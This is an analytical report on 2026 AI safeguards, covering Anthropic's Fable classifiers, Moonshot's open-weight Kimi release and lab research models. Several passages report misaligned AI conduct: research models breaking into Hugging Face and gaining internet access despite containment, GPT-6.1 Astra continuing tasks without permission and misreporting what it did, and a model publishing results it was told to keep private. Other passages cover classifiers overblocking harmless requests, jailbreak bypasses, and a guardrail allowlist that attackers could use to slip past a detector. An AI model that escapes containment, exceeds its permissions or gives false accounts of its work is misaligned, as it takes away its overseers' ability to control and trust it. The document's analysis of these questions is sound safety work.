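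In the original text, which Zvi Mowshowitz also quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable itself would keep answering, but less effectively. Some press reports wrongly described a silent switch to a weaker model. Anthropic listed three methods: changing the user's prompt, adding a steering vector (a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it would have blurred the line between a guardrail and training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

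The company gave a practical reason for secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find its limits, so making one robust enough takes time, while a hidden safeguard can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. This is plausible, since every visible block gives an attacker some information.

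But secrecy also removes the usual way of finding false positives, because users can't report a wrong block they don't know about. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the 0.03% figure. A researcher who tested Fable on machine learning tasks might have unknowingly published scores for a deliberately weakened model. Even users whom the safeguard never affected could have wondered, after any bad answer about training a model, whether Fable had made a mistake or Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answer.

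Anthropic reversed the decision on 10 June, one day after the launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as in the other areas.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, though some critics wanted that removed too. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow down self-improving AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier development and let everyone else have it. Anthropic, by contrast, said it was concerned that Fable would speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It also cited the American lead in chips. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that a company may refuse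 to help its competitors, whatever its mix of motives. That seems fair, but the safety and commercial arguments both support this rule, so it is poor evidence that safety came first.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic had a good deal of evidence at launch that Fable's cybersecurity classifiers were hard to bypass. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. One unnamed partner tried single-turn harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

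On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

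Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. If so, the researchers had got only as far as the safety margin, which had worked as intended. The government still treated the report as grounds for cutting off the product worldwide. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to tell a small jailbreak from a serious one.

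Anthropic has since drafted a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. If the first score is zero, so is the total. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

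Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools attackers already have is sensible for a single flaw but less so for a whole industry. If five companies release equally capable models, a jailbreak of any one gives an attacker little that the other four don't already offer, so jailbreaks of all five could score low while the total danger rises. The score also depends heavily on who picks the tools for comparison.

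To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other techniques. The new classifier also flags more requests that Anthropic itself considers benign, during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

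The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June, several days before the public got Fable back. Mythos has fewer classifiers, but Anthropic knew who its users were, and restricting access to a short list of named organisations can partly substitute for filtering. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of worse performance. More frequent fallbacks to Opus could explain part of this, but the complaints alone are not enough to confirm it.

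### Biology after August

The launch version of the biology classifier was far broader than the cybersecurity one, and an exercise described in the system card helps to explain why. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on three teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The sample was very small, and no team worked without the model. But the result suggested that Mythos 5 could make up for missing expertise, which could also help someone designing a weapon.

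Many harmless aims in medicine also require a dangerous step. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic concluded that it could either block nearly everything at first or delay Fable by weeks or months, and it chose to block.

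Anthropic replaced the classifier on 7 August. Staff had rewritten its constitution with advice from experts, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If people's questions stayed the same, about that share of earlier fallbacks had involved requests that the company now let Fable answer. Many came from people who wanted to understand a lab result or a symptom.

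The loss was modest for those people, because Opus could answer most such questions well. Professional biologists lost much more and recovered little of it in August. Fable still fell back to Opus, by then the newer Opus 5, for questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Fable 5.2 and verified access

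Blocks fell again with a new version on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two areas, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's were for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks can mean that the classifier is more accurate or just more lenient, and outsiders would need the rate of missed attacks to tell which.

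Anthropic relies on verified access for the work that Fable still blocks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial projects to apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. This addresses the problem in the high-risk category, because a reviewer can ask for evidence of authorisation that a classifier doesn't have. Anthropic also limits some access by task instead of by person. Its enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks repairs.

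Verification means that Anthropic decides who is trustworthy. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* accepts that models this capable need safeguards and asks who should decide when a user gets the full model. As with the exemptions from Anthropic's weapons classifiers, an established organisation will probably qualify more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains small but widely used software.

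Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it does drug research and decides which other drug researchers may use its best tool. It reported at launch that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that it was investigating candidates for nine protein targets. An outside scientist who asked Fable for similar help at the time got a response from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic may well be right that it can supervise its own staff more closely than strangers, but an independent body to hear appeals would ease the conflict.

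The safeguards also reduce privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability for 30 days, even for business customers and those who reach the model through another company's cloud. It says that it uses the data only for safety, logs every time a person views it, and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. Keeping the data helps Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests, which no check of a single exchange would reveal. But a law firm or hospital that uses these models has to trust Anthropic with a month of its work.

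### The hold on general release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

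Much of the coverage conflated this hold with another decision in the same essay, to delay the start of the next model's training by at least six weeks, to January. Scripps News lists them separately. The training delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values). The hold on release depends on the classifiers and has no announced end date.

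In June, Anthropic dealt with imprecise classifiers by widening the safety margin and releasing the model anyway. Amodei's wording doesn't make clear whether the classifiers now miss too many attacks or block too many harmless requests. Missed attacks seem more likely to justify a hold. A wide margin compensates for imprecision near the boundary between safe and dangerous requests, but it helps much less against an attacker who can make a dangerous request look plainly safe. Each missed attack can also do more harm when the model is more capable.

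In *Same Song, New Ticker*, TechTrenches is sceptical of the whole announcement. It points out that Anthropic alone sets the dates and decides when the work is good enough, and that Fable 5.2 had gone on sale on schedule, ten days before the company's stock market debut. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out. TechTrenches concedes that an unrelated change to share indexes that day may explain part of the rise.

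A hold on release is easier to observe than a delay in training, because customers can see whether a new model has appeared. They can't see whether the classifiers have reached the standard, or what the standard is. Nearly all the published figures on Fable's classifiers come from Anthropic, including the trigger rate, the 99%, the 85% and the 55%. The company has given evaluators from outside groups such as METR and SecureBio what it calls "employee-like access", so they could in principle check the figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the arrangement but writes that the access has fallen short of that in practice, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

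## Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model anyone can run

Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. By publishing them, it gave up the kind of control Anthropic had over Fable 5. Anthropic could suspend that model worldwide in June, and later bring it back with a new classifier, because only Anthropic and its cloud partners had the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse.

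### What a developer gives up

OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. Moonshot can do the same on its own service, but it can't replace a copy on someone else's servers. It doesn't see the requests sent to that copy, so it can't filter them, and it has no account to close if a user is planning a crime. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* makes the same contrast with hosted services, whose developers can restrict access, monitor use and update safeguards.

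Whoever runs a copy becomes its operator and decides whether it has any guardrails. Moonshot's licence lets people use, alter and redistribute the model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports two conditions, both commercial. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. The law may require operators to do things that the licence does not.

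Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the commands for starting a server, but the model is far too large for a home computer. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the weights of its predecessor, Kimi K3, which is the same size, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Most people will therefore use K3.1 Pro through a company that hosts it, and that company can filter their requests. A group that can afford its own servers can run the model without a host's filters.

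Moonshot ran the model as a service for twelve days before publishing the weights. If a serious fault had emerged in that time, the company could have fixed it before anyone else had a copy.

### What Moonshot's own service filters

As of August 2026, Moonshot AI's developer help page *Error codes* said that the API rejects a request as "high risk" if the input or the model's output triggers a content safety review. People who download the weights don't get this filter.

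In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service and on another company's servers, where no outside filter was running. K3 refused 98% of harmful requests on Moonshot's service and 86.5% on the other servers, so the share that got through rose nearly sevenfold, from about 2% to 13.5%.

The filter also blocked many harmless requests. Moonshot's service refused 70% of those in the test, while the downloaded model on its own refused 4%. Most of the service's refusals were empty replies, which suggests that the filter blocked the requests before the model could answer. The test is designed to catch overcautious systems, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Even so, someone with a legitimate biology question might get a better answer from the downloaded model than from Moonshot's service.

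These comparisons come from one auditor. K3 also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other host, which could explain part of the gap, especially on tests of behaviour. For example, K3 tried to persuade users towards "undermining control" in 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and 95% on the other host, and Agarwal doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the reasoning.

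The 86.5% figure also describes only the weights as Moonshot published them. The refusals come from safety training, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

### Three scores on a hacking test

Moonshot's other protection was meant to keep working after the model was published, because neither prompting nor further training can make a model reveal a skill it never learned. Maier (2026) summarises the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, though nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the skill to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training and the final tuning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

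It then measured the result on a test it had built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint. It passes if it can make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
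| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the safeguard, which few developers do. The results suggest that the removal was not a strong safeguard. The new model gained about 48 points over K3 with the removal and would have gained about 57 without it, so roughly five-sixths of the improvement remained. General programming practice was apparently enough to teach most of the skill.

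Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. All four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. The number of tasks could be a multiple of 21, but if it was 21, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be chance. In that case, it also went from one task above DeepSeek's model to one task below it.

An attacker can make up for a drop of this size by trying more often. If all the tasks are equally hard and attempts succeed independently, a score of 81% within three attempts means that each attempt works about 42.5% of the time, because 1 − 0.575³ ≈ 0.81. With five attempts the released model would reach 1 − 0.575⁵, or about 94%, which is more than the unfiltered model managed in three. The true figure could be lower, because some real tasks may stay out of reach however often the model tries. The operator of a hosted service might notice the repeated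 attempts and stop them, but nobody monitors a private copy.

K3.1 Pro's score depends heavily on the test, so 81% doesn't mean it can break into 81% of the world's software. In an assessment by British and American government institutes, K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, although it had solved a third of Moonshot's tasks. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the strongest comparison models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a wide margin of error for its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability because the estimate rests on that one benchmark.

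### Removing knowledge from the start

Data removal has worked much better in a different setting. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats from the training data. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

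The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times better than existing methods that developers apply after the main training. Someone with more text and computing power could train the model for longer, so the protection isn't permanent, but it increases the effort needed for an attack that nobody can monitor.

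The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had fetched it. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, since an agent that browses the web can look up information that was filtered out of its training data.

That limit probably helps explain Moonshot's weaker result. Moonshot's test gives the model the source code and a hint, so success depends less on remembered facts than on skill at reading programs, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. Moonshot also started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with further training, so K3.1 Pro would have kept whatever K3 learned from its first broad training.

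Models can also work out harmful answers from harmless data. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented facts about drugs and their effects. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. An answer to "what could I use to cause heart failure?" counted as harmful. The team removed every harmful example and trained a small model on the rest. The model had still seen plenty of harmless questions that asked which drug causes an effect, and it learned to reverse the dangerous facts too. After ordinary further training, 43.2% of attacks got a harmful answer.

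When the researchers also removed every mention of a harmful effect, attacks almost never worked, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. The equivalent for hacking might be to remove everything about how programs crash, which would make the model bad at programming.

They got a better balance by inserting short safety verdicts throughout the training text, so that the model learned to judge its output as it wrote and to stop if the verdict was "unsafe". This cut the success rate of attacks after further training to 2.2% and left accuracy at 75%. However, they assumed that attackers could reach the model only through a company's API. Someone who runs the weights could probably prevent the model from writing the verdict. The models also had only 135 million parameters, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in a model like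 Kimi.

### Guardrails that an operator can add

An operator who downloads a model can also download guardrails, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, though both did badly on Bloomberg's financial questions. Others serve narrower purposes. Llama Prompt Guard 2 checks for jailbreaks and planted instructions, and NeMo Guardrails is a framework in which operators write their own rules.

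These tools matter most to people who run small models on their own machines, where no supplier filters anything. Small models may also need them more. Operators often compress a model to fit a phone or an office computer, and *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) cites research indicating that this can weaken the model's safety training. Operators should therefore test the compressed version rather than rely on the developer's results for the full one.

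Zhou and colleagues asked how an operator should connect existing detectors, and did not invent a new one. They built a system that makes four decisions about each request: whether to accept it, which policy applies, whether the retrieved documents support an answer, and whether to release the draft. The system logs every decision, including those to let something pass.

The team then kept the detectors but cut the connections between them. Normally the last check compares the draft with the documents the system has already retrieved. When the team withheld those documents from it, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. An operator who installs several good guardrails but lets each work alone may therefore get much less protection than the guardrails seem to offer. The experiment covered only single questions with single answers, so it can't show how the system would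 handle a conversation like Adam Raine's.

The system checks each request against a list of known harmless patterns before it runs the jailbreak detector. A request that matches goes straight to the model, even if the detector would have flagged it. As a result, the system blocks fewer harmless requests by mistake, but an attacker who learns the patterns could use them to get past the detector.

All of this helps only operators who want a safe service, because an operator who wants an unsafe one will leave the guardrails out.

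### Whether to publish the weights at all

Moonshot says that it doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outside measurements of earlier models make such a lag plausible. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding that two leading open models performed similarly on cyber tasks to closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

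But such comparisons can make an open model look safer than it is. The British and American testers switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models, which the public can't do. An attacker who can't get vetted access to a model like Mythos has to choose between a closed model with its classifiers running and an open model with none. K3.1 Pro could be well behind the frontier and still be the most useful tool that an unvetted attacker can get. DeepSeek's model was already available and scored slightly higher, which weakens this objection to Moonshot's release in particular. The objection to releases of this kind is no weaker, because the developer of each new open model can use the previous one to justify the release.

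The same freedom helps defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. If Fable's classifiers keep blocking a volunteer who maintains such a system, the volunteer can use K3.1 Pro without asking permission.

Researchers benefit too. Agarwal could tell Moonshot's filter apart from its model only because another company was able to host the weights. A downloaded model also stays the same until the person running it changes it, so other researchers can repeat a test months later, which they can't count on with ChatGPT.

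Organisations that run a model themselves also depend less on an outside provider. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that published weights would let other organisations host the model themselves. An organisation with its own copy would also have kept working through the nineteen days when Fable was unavailable. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to leave a month of patients' records with Anthropic.

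The privacy argument is strongest for small models, which fit on machines a clinic or law office already owns and add little to what an attacker can do. K3.1 Pro offers that privacy only to organisations with a lot of hardware, and it can do far more harm. The case for publishing a model that size depends more on defenders getting to the flaws before attackers do. A three-month lag gives them some time, though perhaps not enough for the people who maintain the old, neglected software Moonshot has in mind.

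## Research models that reached outside the laboratory in 2026

Moonshot gave up control of Kimi K3.1 Pro by publishing its weights. A model that never leaves its developer's laboratory ought to be much easier to keep safe, but by 2026 laboratories were testing agents that could act on other computers. While models only wrote text, the case for loosening a research model's safeguards was fairly sound. The model had no public users, so its false answers misled no customers and its dangerous answers reached only the people studying it. Some research also requires looser safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a computer can't show how well it would do so.

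### What helpful-only models are for

In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) describes tests on several helpful-only versions of the model from different points in training. Helpful-only versions comply without refusing. Anthropic also tested versions with safety training and the version it planned to release.

Some early open models were close to helpful-only because nobody had trained them to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that several popular ones were highly unsafe. Adding a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the training data, made Meta's LLaMA substantially safer. Adding too many made it refuse harmless questions, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

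Developers mainly use helpful-only models to measure ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses to attempt 70% of them. If the refusals fall evenly across easy and hard tasks, it will score 0.3 × 60% = 18%. A developer who mistook 18% for the model's ability might choose safeguards that are too weak, since one good jailbreak could recover the other 42 points. A more capable successor that refused more often could look less dangerous.

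Anthropic found that, without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most cybersecurity tests. With safeguards, the two performed about equally, so tests of the guarded version alone would not have shown the improvement.

Researchers can also measure how much a model would help a person do harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial from the six other developers it reviewed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

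Helpful-only models are also useful for building and testing guardrails, such as Anthropic's weapons classifiers. A model prone to refusing would do badly at writing harmful training examples, and red teamers need an unrestricted answer to compare with a jailbreak's result.

### Tests that affected outsiders

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing with relaxed safeguards had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google reported over the next two months.

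OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the classifiers that protect its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it runs such tests partly to decide which safeguards a model will need on release. Anthropic's models were also running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards as part of a test, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no person directed.

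Guardrails on public models hindered Hugging Face's defence against the intrusion. The team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, as Fortune (2026) reports. It then switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Extending the same guardrails to every model would have made the defence harder, because the team needed help with the kind of work that the classifiers block.

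### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now changes its protections as a model moves from research to internal and then external deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* defines three of these protections. Security measures limit what a model can access or affect, monitoring detects worrying behaviour so the company can respond, and alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely. OpenAI also relies on controls in the system around the model, such as the classifiers in its products.

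The table compares the stages. The row on who can be harmed follows from what the model can reach at each one.

| | Research | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Training and testing in closed environments | Practical work by OpenAI's staff | Use by customers and the public |
| Who can be harmed | OpenAI, and outsiders if the model gets out | OpenAI, and anyone whose data or systems the model can reach | Users, and the people their use affects |
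| Trust in alignment | Low, because it is still uncertain | Higher, because the model has wider access | Highest, because strangers rely on the model |
| Main protections | Limits on reach, with monitoring | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring | Alignment and product-level controls |

During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model to behave well, so it tries to contain any bad behaviour. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone isn't enough.

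A later incident supports that conclusion. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access despite the new restrictions. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Like the self-harm scores in the Raine family's complaint, the alert could protect people only if it led to action.

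Limiting what a model can reach can offer less protection during internal deployment, because the model needs access to do its work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's staff can let a model use the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems. The company's main concerns at this stage are models that bypass security limits or send sensitive data where it shouldn't go.

Far fewer people use these models than use ChatGPT, but they use them heavily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour. With such heavy use, failures too rare for a test to find can appear before any customer has the model.

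OpenAI paused access to a model it had trained for long tasks after limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in one case the model published benchmark results despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI restored staff access after improving the safeguards. It disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

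Some harm from internal use could reach the public much later. Models now write much of the code that their developers use to build the next generation. Transformer argues that a model could hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end, and that this would be hard to catch because nobody yet knows the right answer to a research question.

When OpenAI deploys a model externally, it is used by people the company hasn't chosen, for purposes it can't easily check. They may also give the model access to their own files, for example through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An employee who sees an agent exceed its instructions can report it to the team that built it, but a customer may not know what the agent was supposed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that development should be safe inside the company too, but that for users "we have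 an extremely high bar" (quoted in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Israel National News).

The scheme makes sense only if OpenAI's trust in a model grows for good reasons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company can't test a model in every situation and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes monitoring as an extra defence but doesn't accept it as a lasting answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. He argues that if OpenAI only patches each failure as it appears, the underlying fault will remain while the models get better at exploiting it. That is a serious objection to giving such a model wider access, but a weaker one to studying it under close restrictions.

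### Reviews, pauses and a model held back

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its earlier rules focused on release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area needed adequate safeguards before deployment. Only models that reached the more dangerous "Critical" level also needed safeguards during development.

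That rule leaves a gap because a developer has to test a model's full ability to learn whether it is Critical, and the test itself can cause harm before anyone knows the result. Anyone reviewing the test beforehand doesn't have the model's score, so they have to assume the model might do well.

The incidents also slowed training. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such documents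 as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic paused some work as well. It stopped third-party cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier parts of those models' reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Axios notes that Anthropic had previously argued that its safeguards made an immediate pause unnecessary.

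It is hard to tell from the length of a pause whether it was long enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But the companies set most of those standards themselves, and state laws place few requirements on internal use.

On 28 September OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in that month's training incident. In tests, Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but that this persistence made it harder to keep the model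 within its authority.

A content filter wouldn't have solved this, because the fault was in how Astra pursued permitted tasks. Anthropic, by contrast, held back general release over the quality of its misuse classifiers. OpenAI has since published safety reports on GPT-6.2, so holding back one model didn't stop the series.

Outsiders are beginning to examine such decisions. In November OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face incident, showed a "loss of control".

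### Do research models need production guardrails?

The case for giving research models the same guardrails as production models starts with Hugging Face, which was harmed by models it wasn't using. In Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. On this view, the harm a model can do depends on what it can reach, so a lack of public users doesn't protect people outside the lab. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also warns that risks now emerge during development.

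A model without public users can still have many users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an idea of the possible scale. Transformer also points out that a malicious employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, could misuse a helpful-only model. Keeping the model off the internet would do little to stop an employee from taking its output.

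The argument against putting production guardrails on research models is that refusals would spoil the research. A classifier that blocks hacking would block most of a hacking test. It might well have prevented the break-in, but the developer would then have had to choose safeguards for the public without knowing how dangerous the model was. OpenAI adds that blocking an action prevents researchers from learning what the model would otherwise have done.

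This is a good reason to remove refusals from some tests, but not to relax the limits on where the model can act. A test can measure whether a model is able to break into a practice system without giving it any route to a real company. Those limits are guardrails too, and they interfere with the measurement much less than refusals do. Research models therefore need their own guardrails, in some respects stricter than those of a public service, but the 2026 incidents don't show that they need the same ones.

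OpenAI had such limits in July, but the models got past them. Refusals had been reduced and classifiers were off, so fewer protections remained when those limits failed. A developer that removes one protection for a test should therefore strengthen the others first, or postpone the test if it can't.

Some tests also require access to real systems. The AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one test, and Axios reports that the model took unauthorised actions online. The developer can't rely on isolation in such tests, so there is a much stronger case for keeping at least some product-level guardrails.

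The case for production guardrails is even stronger for everyday internal work. An employee who wants an agent to fix a bug seldom needs a version that will help with a cyberattack, so the guardrails would usually interfere little with the work. As OpenAI points out, they would still hide some behaviour from researchers, but a record of the blocked attempt would preserve part of the evidence. Losing the rest seems acceptable when the agent is working on live systems.

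## Laws that treat a service differently from a research model

In 2026 developers still set most of the rules for their research models. Legislators and courts have concentrated on what happens after release. The Air Canada ruling and California's SB 243, for example, concern what a chatbot tells its users. China's rules apply only once someone offers a service to the public, and the European Union's mostly apply once a model goes on the market. But California, New York and Illinois have started to regulate what the largest developers do with models they haven't released.

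### China's release test

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. The Measures therefore cover a chatbot that a bank offers its customers, but not one it runs only for its own staff. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text more lenient toward immature services than the April draft.

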